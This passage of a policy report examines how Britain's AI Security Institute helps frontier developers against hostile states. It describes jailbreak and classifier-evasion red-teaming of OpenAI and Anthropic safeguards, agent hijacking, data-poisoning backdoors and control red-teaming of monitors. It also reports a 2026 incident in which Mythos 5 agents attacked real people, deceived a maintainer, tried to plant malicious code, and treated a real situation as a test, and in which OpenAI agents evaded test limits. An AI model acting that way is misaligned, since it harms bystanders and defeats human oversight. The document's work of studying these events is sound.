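The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day the institute published the result. Peter Haigh, writing in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argued that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. The practical advice was familiar. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises it as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Many organisations will find it very difficult to install fixes that quickly.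 Even in the government's own pilot, which had specialists on hand, finding the flaws was easier than getting people to check and repair them.

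## How far the institute helps developers withstand hostile states

The institute helps frontier developers mostly by attacking their safeguards against misuse and telling them what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic say this work has made their products harder to abuse, but it would do very little to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model. The institute's clearest contribution to preventing theft is its part in a research programme on protecting model weights, which the government announced in January 2026. Developers get practical help against spies mainly from the NCSC, the NPSA, MI5 and the police.

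### Five routes into a developer

A foreign state can compromise a frontier developer's work in at least five ways. Its hackers can break into the company's network and copy its model weights. It can recruit an employee, or get one of its own people hired. It can tamper with something the company buys, such as chips, cloud services or software. It can plant poisoned documents on the web for the company to collect as training data.

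The fifth way is distillation, in which the state, or a company in its territory, sends the public model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require access to the company's systems. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs much less than starting from nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of doing this.

| Route | Who acts in Britain | What the institute adds |
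| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking the network | The NCSC advises companies and helps after serious attacks; GCHQ gathers intelligence on foreign hackers | Tests of how well AI can hack; a share in the research on protecting weights |
| Insiders | The NPSA advises on vetting; MI5 investigates; the police make arrests | Tests of how well companies monitor AI agents, which are only one kind of insider |
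| Supply chain | The NCSC advises; LASR funds research; ministers can block some takeovers | Its partnership in LASR; research on verifying hardware and software |
| Poisoned data | The NCSC and the government's code of practice offer guidance | The 2025 poisoning study |
| Distillation | Mostly the developer itself, by spotting and closing accounts | Research on what a model's answers give away |

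The agencies also know things that a developer can't learn from its own logs, such as which companies a foreign service has chosen as targets. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke in October of a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). That figure covers state threats in general, so it is a poor guide to how often spies target AI companies.

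Keeping out a capable intelligence service is much harder than keeping out criminals. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five security levels for developers, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states.

### Testing safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic

The best accounts of how the institute works with developers are two company posts from September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems. In practice, the help with security has mostly meant protecting those systems against misuse.

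The tests with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of two products, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's team combined specialists in biosecurity with specialists in attacking AI systems. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them much more than a customer gets:

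- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of switching off particular defences in order to test the others separately

The team would find a way past a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the team would try again. The two sides met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its classifiers, the models that judge whether text is harmful. Some of the faults were in how OpenAI had configured the product, and let harmful material in or out without triggering any check.

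OpenAI reported that by the end of the tests, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI, which had turned off bans for the tests, would probably have banned a real attacker. This is decent evidence of improvement, but OpenAI published no success rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how large it was. A ban would also be less of an obstacle to a state that can open thousands of accounts than to a lone terrorist.

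The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran similar tests for Anthropic. They attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for attempts to get dangerous help, and worked with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, so that the testers could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also gave them access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see whether a change to an attack was helping.

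The testers found ways to mislead the classifiers with false context and to disguise harmful requests. One attack exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard system instead of patching it against that attack alone. The testers also built software that automatically improved weak attacks, and it produced an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't separate the institute's findings from CAISI's, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

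OpenAI's post also describes a test closer to what a hostile intelligence service would do, but CAISI ran it. CAISI's experts found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the flaws let them take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was fully AI security work, although it protected OpenAI's customers rather than its model weights.

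### What a thief leaves behind

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of GPT-5, the copy would come without the monitoring models and classifiers that the institute had helped to improve, because those are separate programs on OpenAI's servers. The only safeguard in the weights would be the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the service could remove by retraining the model.

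Even that might be unnecessary, because developers make helpful-only versions of their models for their own testing, as both companies' posts show. An intruder who could choose which files to steal would presumably take one of those.

Better safeguards help against a state that hasn't stolen anything. Its hackers may use a commercial chatbot through ordinary accounts, the danger Peter Kyle described in Munich, and a developer that watches for misuse has some chance of catching them. Account monitoring also helps against distillation, because thousands of accounts sending similar questions around the clock look odd. But a classifier built to detect questions about pathogens would be little use against distillation, because someone copying a model's ability in mathematics or programming asks about those subjects, and each question looks innocent on its own.

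The access that makes these tests effective also creates a risk, because a spy who got into the institute might find descriptions of several developers' defences and a list of ways round them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* treats outside testers as a possible route for theft and tampering, and proposes matching security controls to the depth of access. The institute strengthened its own testing systems in autumn 2026 with the NCSC's help, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

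### A programme to protect weights

The closest thing in Britain to a scheme for frontier developers is a joint research programme run by DSIT, the institute and the NCSC. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) introduced it on 29 January with a request for information from industry and universities. The document listed the theft of models, including their weights, as the first of several possible attacks, followed by the theft of data that AI systems process, attempts to change or disrupt a system's behaviour, and damage to security by AI agents. It referred to "sophisticated attackers" without naming hostile states, but few others have the means to steal a frontier model.

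Weights are hard to protect because a working model has to use them constantly. A company has to load them onto many chips in a data centre to run the model, and each machine, and each person who maintains it, is a possible source of a leak. Strong protection also tends to slow the system down, and the government said it wanted methods that did not undermine performance.

The programme set out eight possible areas of research. Several are about limiting what can leave the data centre:

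- Cross-domain systems are controlled gateways between networks with different levels of trust, which governments already use for secret work. In principle, a gateway could let a model's answers out and block anything that looked like a file of weights.
- Digital rights management would use cryptography to make copied weights harder to use, much as film companies try to do with films.
- Monitoring would cover the fast links between AI chips, where ordinary security tools may not see an intruder moving data, and the behaviour of the system as a whole.

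Another group concerns whether the machines can be trusted. With attestation, a computer produces evidence that it is running the approved hardware, software and weights, so a developer could detect a swapped component or an altered model. Confidential computing uses chip features to shield data even while a program is using it. The government also asked about advanced cryptography that could reduce how much of the data and the model is exposed.

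The eighth area covers distillation and related attacks, in which someone learns about a model, or extracts parts of it, from its answers.

In one reply, the Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), an industry group, warned that ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders away from a model's weights but often leaves them open to the cloud provider's own administrators. A developer can vet its own engineers but must rely on the provider to vet those administrators, so even a company with careful staff can still be exposed. The CCC exists to promote confidential computing, so its recommendation of the technology was predictable, but the problem it describes is real.

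None of the eight areas covers vetting staff. Work in those areas could still limit the harm a malicious employee does, because a system that never releases the weights in readable form protects them from engineers as well as hackers.

The January document showed that the work was at an early stage, because the government was still asking who would buy better protection and how much investment the threat justified. The document offered no funding. Companies had until the end of February to reply in up to five pages, and the government planned to use the replies to choose research priorities and design pilots. As of 26 October, AISI's blog listed no post whose title or summary was about the theft of weights. The NCSC may have published results elsewhere, or the partners may be keeping them secret, and the break-up of DSIT in July may have slowed the work.

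The government also has a commercial motive. It wants Britain to be "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment", and a company deciding where to put a data centre will consider who could break into it. This probably makes the programme more likely to last, because it ties developers' security to economic growth, which ministers would pursue anyway.

### AI agents as insiders

The institute may be able to help developers with insider threats more than its public documents suggest, but only when the insider is an AI agent. Frontier developers use AI agents to write much of their code, and those agents may have permissions that would be useful to a spy. A hostile state could try to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, or plant a backdoor in the model that runs it.

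Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to watch what AI agents do. In December 2025 AISI published an adversarial test of monitors meant to detect sabotage by coding agents. In July 2026 it described how its Control Red Team had been attacking the internal monitors of frontier companies. The institute does this work mainly because it worries that a model might act against its developer unprompted. But a monitor can flag an agent copying weights to an unfamiliar server whether or not a foreign government is behind it. This seems to be where the institute's research on loss of control is most useful against states. Few other government bodies could do this work, because it requires access to the companies' systems and people who know how models misbehave.

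It wouldn't catch an engineer with a grudge and a USB stick, of course.

### Poisoned data

The institute's most useful published work on sabotage is the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. Anthropic called it the largest investigation of poisoning to date.

The study is useful to developers because it suggests that a filter can remove nearly all poisoned documents and still leave enough to compromise a model. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into a huge collection of web pages and the developer's filter removes 99% of them. The remaining 250 would be a tiny share of the data, but that number was enough in the study. A developer that accepts the result therefore has to look for small numbers of suspicious documents, check where its data came from, and test the finished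 model for hidden triggers.

In a call for projects on the AI supply chain, LASR asked for cryptographic signatures on weights and datasets, which would show whether someone had altered them in transit. Signatures are only part of the remedy, because they help with data from a known supplier but not much with data from the open web, where a page's author may have poisoned it before publishing.

### Voluntary standards

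The NCSC's general advice to AI developers is older than most of this work. In November 2023 the NCSC and the American cyber security agency published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT used the guidelines as the basis for a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security and consulted on a draft from May to August 2024. The draft's 12 principles included making staff aware of threats, modelling how an attacker might get in, and identifying, tracking and protecting the organisation's assets, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The final code, published in January 2025, has 13 principles.

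The code is for anyone who builds or runs an AI system, so much of it is basic for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. DSIT hoped developers would adopt it to stand out from their competitors. That incentive works for security that customers check, but a customer can't see how well OpenAI protects its weights and may not suffer if someone steals them. The thief could use the stolen model to attack people who have no contract with the developer.

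The companies share good practice through their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Issue Brief* argues that developers need ordinary security measures, such as clear policies and physical protection, as well as new ones designed for the particular risks of frontier models.

The institute entered this field in autumn 2026. On 22 September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute set out its approach on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that rapid progress had overtaken several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It sees new technical practices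 and controls for those dangers as the most urgent need. It plans to work them out with developers, and they could later become formal standards.

This emphasis on development is a change for a body best known for testing models just before release. It could also help prevent theft, because a model is worth stealing as soon as it works. A spy who copies the weights three months before launch has the model before any paying customer, and pre-deployment testing does not prevent that.

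The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it has no legal powers to do so. A company may be more candid about its weaknesses with an adviser than with a regulator. But because taking part is voluntary, the developers with the worst security may be the least likely to do it. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies among the gaps in British policy, and recommended that the government act on each gap.

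### What the law adds

British law does more to punish spies than to make developers protect themselves. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Model weights should qualify as trade secrets, since they are valuable and their owners keep them confidential. The Act also made it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service with its activities in Britain. Its sabotage offence covers damage to electronic systems as well as buildings, so it could apply to someone who secretly altered a model for a hostile state.

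The trade secrets offence covers conduct in Britain, whoever owns the secret, but it covers conduct entirely abroad only when the secret belongs to or is held by a British person or company. It therefore does not cover a Russian hacker in Moscow who copies an American company's model weights from a data centre in Texas, and American prosecutors would have to handle that case.

The government screens investments partly to stop hostile states from buying technology they can't steal. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor who wants more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of the AI industry, must notify the government first. Ministers can attach conditions or block the deal. They can also intervene in sales and licences of technology, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company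 in Beijing. These powers matter more for British start-ups and university spin-offs than for OpenAI or Anthropic, in which a hostile government is unlikely to get a large stake through a UK deal.

Neither Act sets a minimum standard of security for model weights. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would bring large data centres under rules like those for energy and water companies. That would help protect weights stored in Britain, but the rules are mainly about keeping services running, and weights can be stolen without interrupting a service.

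### A recruiter in London

A hypothetical case shows how these bodies would work together. An engineer in the London office of an American developer gets a message on a professional networking site, in which a consultancy in another country offers £2,000 for a short report on AI trends. A foreign intelligence service runs the consultancy.

The first defence is advice, and the NPSA runs a campaign on this kind of approach. In 2023 McCallum said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. With luck the engineer recognises the pattern and tells the company's security team, which can report the approach to the authorities. MI5 may then recognise the consultancy from other cases and warn other companies.

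Suppose the engineer says nothing and writes the report, which contains no secrets. The consultancy pays promptly, asks for something more specific, and eventually wants internal documents. MI5 is now the body most likely to find out, perhaps because it is already watching the people behind the consultancy. It can investigate but cannot arrest anyone, so counter-terrorism police would detain the engineer, and prosecutors would decide on charges under the National Security Act.

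If nobody notices, the recruiter asks for the weights. Whether the engineer succeeds then depends almost entirely on the company. It matters whether anyone in London has permission to copy the whole model, whether the system would allow one person to do it alone, and whether it would raise an alarm if a very large file started to move. The NCSC can advise on all of this beforehand and help investigate afterwards, but it doesn't run the company's network. The research programme on weights might one day lead to a technical way of making such a copy useless.

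The institute has almost no role unless the theft succeeds. It then becomes important because it has probably tested the stolen model, possibly with the safeguards off. Within hours, it could give ministers an assessment that hardly anyone else in the British government could provide of what the foreign service can now do, including how well the model hacks, whether it could help with a biological weapon, and which of its abilities are new. The NCSC could then warn the organisations most at risk.

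But the government would have to know about the theft. The committee also listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps, and a company embarrassed by a theft might prefer to keep it secret or tell only the authorities in its home country.

The case is invented but plausible. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The files were about chips and data centre software and contained no model weights. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States to hide that Ding was in China.

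### Where the companies are

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so they are far from the British bodies that could protect them and, as the committee noted, beyond the reach of British law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Britain can protect the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, their staff and any weights held in British data centres. The companies and the American government are responsible for protecting the rest, and RAND has studied how they could jointly strengthen the industry's security.

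Distance matters much less for the institute's own speciality. If the company allows it, the institute can attack a classifier or test a monitor as well from London as from San Francisco, and an improvement to OpenAI's safeguards protects British users wherever the servers are. Vetting an engineer or inspecting a data centre, however, requires someone on site with local authority. This partly explains why the institute has done much more against misuse than against theft. It also explains why the government is trying to attract secure data centres to Britain, since the weights of American models would then be somewhere the NCSC and the police can reach.

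## The 2026 testing incident and the American hold on model access

The institute can test an American company's model from London only as long as the company and the American government allow it. Two events in 2026 were relevant to that access. In July, AI agents that the institute was testing took action against real people on the internet. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from the institute. The reported reason was unrelated to the July incident.

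### What happened in July

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. In 122 runs across the two ranges, it asked seven models to obtain a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had been acting against people who had no part in the test. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

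They then searched all 122 runs and found 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent, which persisted for a long time. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive a maintainer.

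Mythos 5 did something of this kind in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The institute had also set up the test in ways that made such behaviour more likely.

### The conditions that allowed it

No agent broke out of the institute's isolated test systems or attacked its other computers. The institute had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time.

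The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the institute's instructions made it harder by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the test. The error only partly explains the agents' behaviour, since they also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

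Nobody was watching the runs live, either. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, so up to three days passed before the institute's general security monitoring detected anything.

AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, in which an agent could do the most damage online.

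Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes similar incidents that summer, in which other testers' environments accidentally gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems. In the institute's case, the connection was deliberate.

### Who was told, and what harm was found

The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. By then it had told GitHub, the code-sharing website where much of the activity took place. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, and worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. The institute also contacted other people affected, and continued the investigation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

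AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though a few actions had limited, contained effects. Harm was avoided mostly because people were careful. A reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only on an isolated system. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance when a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

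The finding of no harm comes from the organisation that ran the tests. The institute therefore planned an outside review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. As of 26 October, the institute's blog listed no result from that review.

### Why Mythos 5 did it

The institute's first report did not establish whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test as a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. As in July, Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This was true in the simulation but had been false in July.

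A mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also attacked often in situations where it told researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

This makes monitoring harder, because someone who finds a plausible remark about a simulation in a model's reasoning may conclude that nothing is wrong. The researchers recommended that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning describes the situation as a test.

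### The pause and the new controls

After the incident the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October AISI reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC:

- Its cyber ranges now have tighter controls on internet access, which staff must justify each time.
- New monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and is meant to flag or block actions that are out of scope.
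- Staff now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

The institute then resumed most of its evaluations, about two months after the alert. Its other work had continued in the meantime. On 28 September, for example, it published its results on the unauthorised attacks GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulations.

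The institute described the three changes as a first phase. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, but its blog had listed no results by 26 October. The audit is important because earlier agents had the same open connection and the institute was not monitoring them in real time.

The new controls may make the tests less informative. A real attacker has the internet, and a model that can't look up a tool or a software manual may seem weaker than it is. Insurance Journal reported that some security experts made this argument against simply cutting models off from the internet. The head of Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, also joined the debate. The Next Web (2026) noted that Irregular had a stake in the debate, since its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. The institute's compromise,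 controlled access with a stated reason, seems sensible, but it depends on someone correctly predicting what an agent will do with the access.

Allied governments drew similar lessons. In October three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. NIST, the standards agency, acted through the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, which by then had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The practices include securing the monitors, checking containment before restarting and notifying the government. The document's definition of an incident covers agents that breach "explicit or implicit" limits, so July's events would probably count even though nobody had spelled the limits out.

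Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is close to what the institute did in July.

### Why a state would spy on an evaluator

The July incident involved AI agents escaping, but a foreign intelligence service would be more interested in breaking into the institute, which receives material from several rival developers that no customer sees.

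A spy who stole a login to an unreleased model with its filters off could not copy the weights if the developer kept them on its own servers, as most do. But until someone noticed and cancelled the login, the spy's colleagues could use the model to look for weaknesses in other countries' networks or to train another model on its outputs (distillation).

The institute's records of developers' weaknesses would be valuable too, especially before the developers had fixed them. Its classified tests could reveal what Britain knows about other countries' weapons, and its unpublished results would show a rival government how far American models had advanced.

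The same problem affects private testers. The Next Web reported that three AI companies had used the same testing firm, so a single mistake or break-in there could affect all three. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirmed that the firm's own incident involved "a few" customers, but said it had no evidence that anyone had breached their systems or leaked their data.

The software an evaluator examines may also be hostile. Since the renaming, the institute has had instructions to test models from any country, and it has examined several open models from Chinese developers. If a state had planted hidden behaviour in one of them, the institute would be running that state's software on its own computers. No source reports that this has happened. But an experiment in April 2026 showed how much an agent can learn about its testers. The institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in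 an isolated environment and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### What is public about its defences

The institute released tools for isolating AI agents in August 2025, and in March 2026 it released a test of whether agents can break out of a common kind of isolation. In July it described the search for faults in its own cloud systems. The changes it made after the incident should also help against spies, since a monitor that detects an agent sending data to an unexpected place may also detect a human intruder doing so.

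The response on 28 July is mildly encouraging for the same reason. The agent set off a general alarm for unusual data leaving the institute, and staff acted on it quickly. But a professional spy would try harder to look normal, and even the agents had up to three days to act.

Much less is public about staff and storage. The institute's blog posts do not appear to cover how it vets staff, how it separates one developer's material from another's, or whether a foreign state has ever tried to break in. Withholding some of this information is sensible, because details would help an attacker, but it means developers have to rely on private assurances when they decide how much access to give.

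*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that AI companies lacked the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a state that wants the weights has little reason to target the institute. It might still do so for the institute's findings, which cover several companies.

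### The White House's request

In early August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The scheme began to affect Britain in September.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before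 UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior American official told Politico more bluntly that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

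Anthropic appeared to comply. It declined to comment to Politico, but when it announced Mythos 5.1 it had promised to work with the American government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company replied to Kelly before the publication of *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the request or what either company thought of it.

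Accounts also differ on how firm the request was. Stan and Reuters write that the White House asked, while Butcher writes that it ordered. Even if it was only a request, the companies had reason to be careful about refusing. Bloomberg reported that, earlier in 2026, the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

### The American and British cases

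The American position is easier to defend than the official made it sound. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. A government that gets it early can repair its own networks before others start looking for the same flaws. Sharing the model with outside testers also increases the risk of theft, though the official did not make that argument.

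The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing scheme. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under freedom of information law. People outside government therefore can't tell whether American agencies really had been the first to review "every" new model, or how long a review was supposed to take.

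The effect on Britain depends on how long the developer waits to launch the model after the American review. If the review takes a week and the launch comes a month later, the institute loses little. If the developer launches as soon as the review ends, British testers get the model no earlier than criminals do. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they need the warning just as much. The institute could presumably still test the public version as a paying customer, but with the safeguards on, it would learn much less about what someone who stole the model or a determined attacker could do.

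The United States also gives up some protection for its own users, because British testers have found flaws in American products that the companies then fixed.

British ministers made these arguments quietly, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied in private. The confirmation to Bloomberg came from an unnamed official, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

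### The reversal

The lobbying seems to have worked. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, called this a softer stance on international AI safety. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

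Later events support the report, at least for OpenAI. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the institute's Zero Energy results on 2 December. The results came from OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which the institute could hardly have tested without OpenAI's help. This shows cooperation but not necessarily access before release. The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. The company and the institute published their analyses of the July incident on the same day in October, but the analyses concerned Mythos 5, a model the institute already had.

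Relations between the two governments' testers seem to have survived. On 12 October AISI named CAISSI among the technical authorities it worked with.

### What Britain depends on

The September episode showed that a developer's willingness may not be enough to secure voluntary access, because its own government can object. Until then, the obvious weakness had been that a developer might refuse. Anthropic had given the institute unusually deep access to its safeguards in 2025, but it still held back Mythos 5.1.

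Britain regained access within weeks, which suggests that the US government places some value on the institute's work or the wider alliance. But neither Butcher nor Reuters mentions a written guarantee, and an administration that changed its mind twice in two months could do so again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute now has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers.

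Without access to closed American models, the institute could still do some of its work, such as developing testing methods, funding research and examining open models, which need nobody's permission. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so British testers would not have to wait long for a comparable model even if Washington cut off access permanently.

An American hold may apply even to developers based in Britain. The first reports of the White House's request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher, citing The Telegraph, lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. If that is correct, the American government had a say in whether a company headquartered in London could show its models to the British state.

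## October to December 2026: loss of control becomes a national security matter

On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for frontier AI. That month he also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, as he later reminded MPs in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). By the end of November he was warning that people could lose control of AI. The institute's founding plan had included that danger, back when the institute still had "safety" in its name. The government now began to treat it as a matter for the NCSC and possibly for a cyber security law.

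The institute had never stopped studying loss of control. Ministers probably paid more attention in 2026 because AI agents had started to attack real organisations. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about several OpenAI agents that got round the limits of a test in July. The agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

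An agent that has escaped its developer's control looks much like any other hacker to the organisation under attack, so the NCSC is an obvious body to involve. But OpenAI can shut down its own agent once somebody tells it about the attack, a remedy that isn't available when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

The older term "AI safety" also came back into use. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, still used the government's broad definition of the term. Burnham's office also used it when he set out his plans for the G20.

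### The measures of 12 October

Narayan announced the government's first measures at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day the institute published its paper on best practice for developers. Some were firm decisions. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that Narayan and two other ministers would lead the "urgent use" of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, building on earlier pilots. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would run a cross-government programme against cyber attacks. The institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, now that the American hold had ended.

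The government had started work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but it had no plan to announce and gave no date for one. The NCSC, the institute and the culture department, which has a cyber minister, were to develop ways to contain such incidents. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. A joint plan makes sense because the NCSC knows how to deal with network intruders and the institute knows how agents behave, partly from its own tests in July.

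The possible changes to the law were the least settled part. The Cabinet Office said the government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from new AI risks, including loss of control. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The institute's July incident included some, such as the malicious code that a reviewer refused. Ministers still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to follow the rules. Muncaster wrote that there "will" be amendments to the Bill, but the government said only that it would explore them.

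Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting would work only if organisations could see what their agents were doing. One of OpenAI's agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. Baker's company sells security products, but her point is sound because organisations can't report incidents they haven't noticed. She also said much would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined an incident.

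That definition also matters for state threats. If an "AI incident" means an AI system doing something its operator didn't intend, then a rule on reporting AI incidents wouldn't cover a spy copying a model's weights. The Bill's ordinary rules on reporting cyber attacks might cover the theft if it happened in a British data centre.

Richard Wainwright of Okta, another security company, wanted kill switches for rogue agents considered for the Bill. A switch could stop an agent that a hostile state had hijacked if the developer still controlled the system it ran on, but it couldn't stop a stolen copy running on the thief's own computers.

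### The committee's ten gaps

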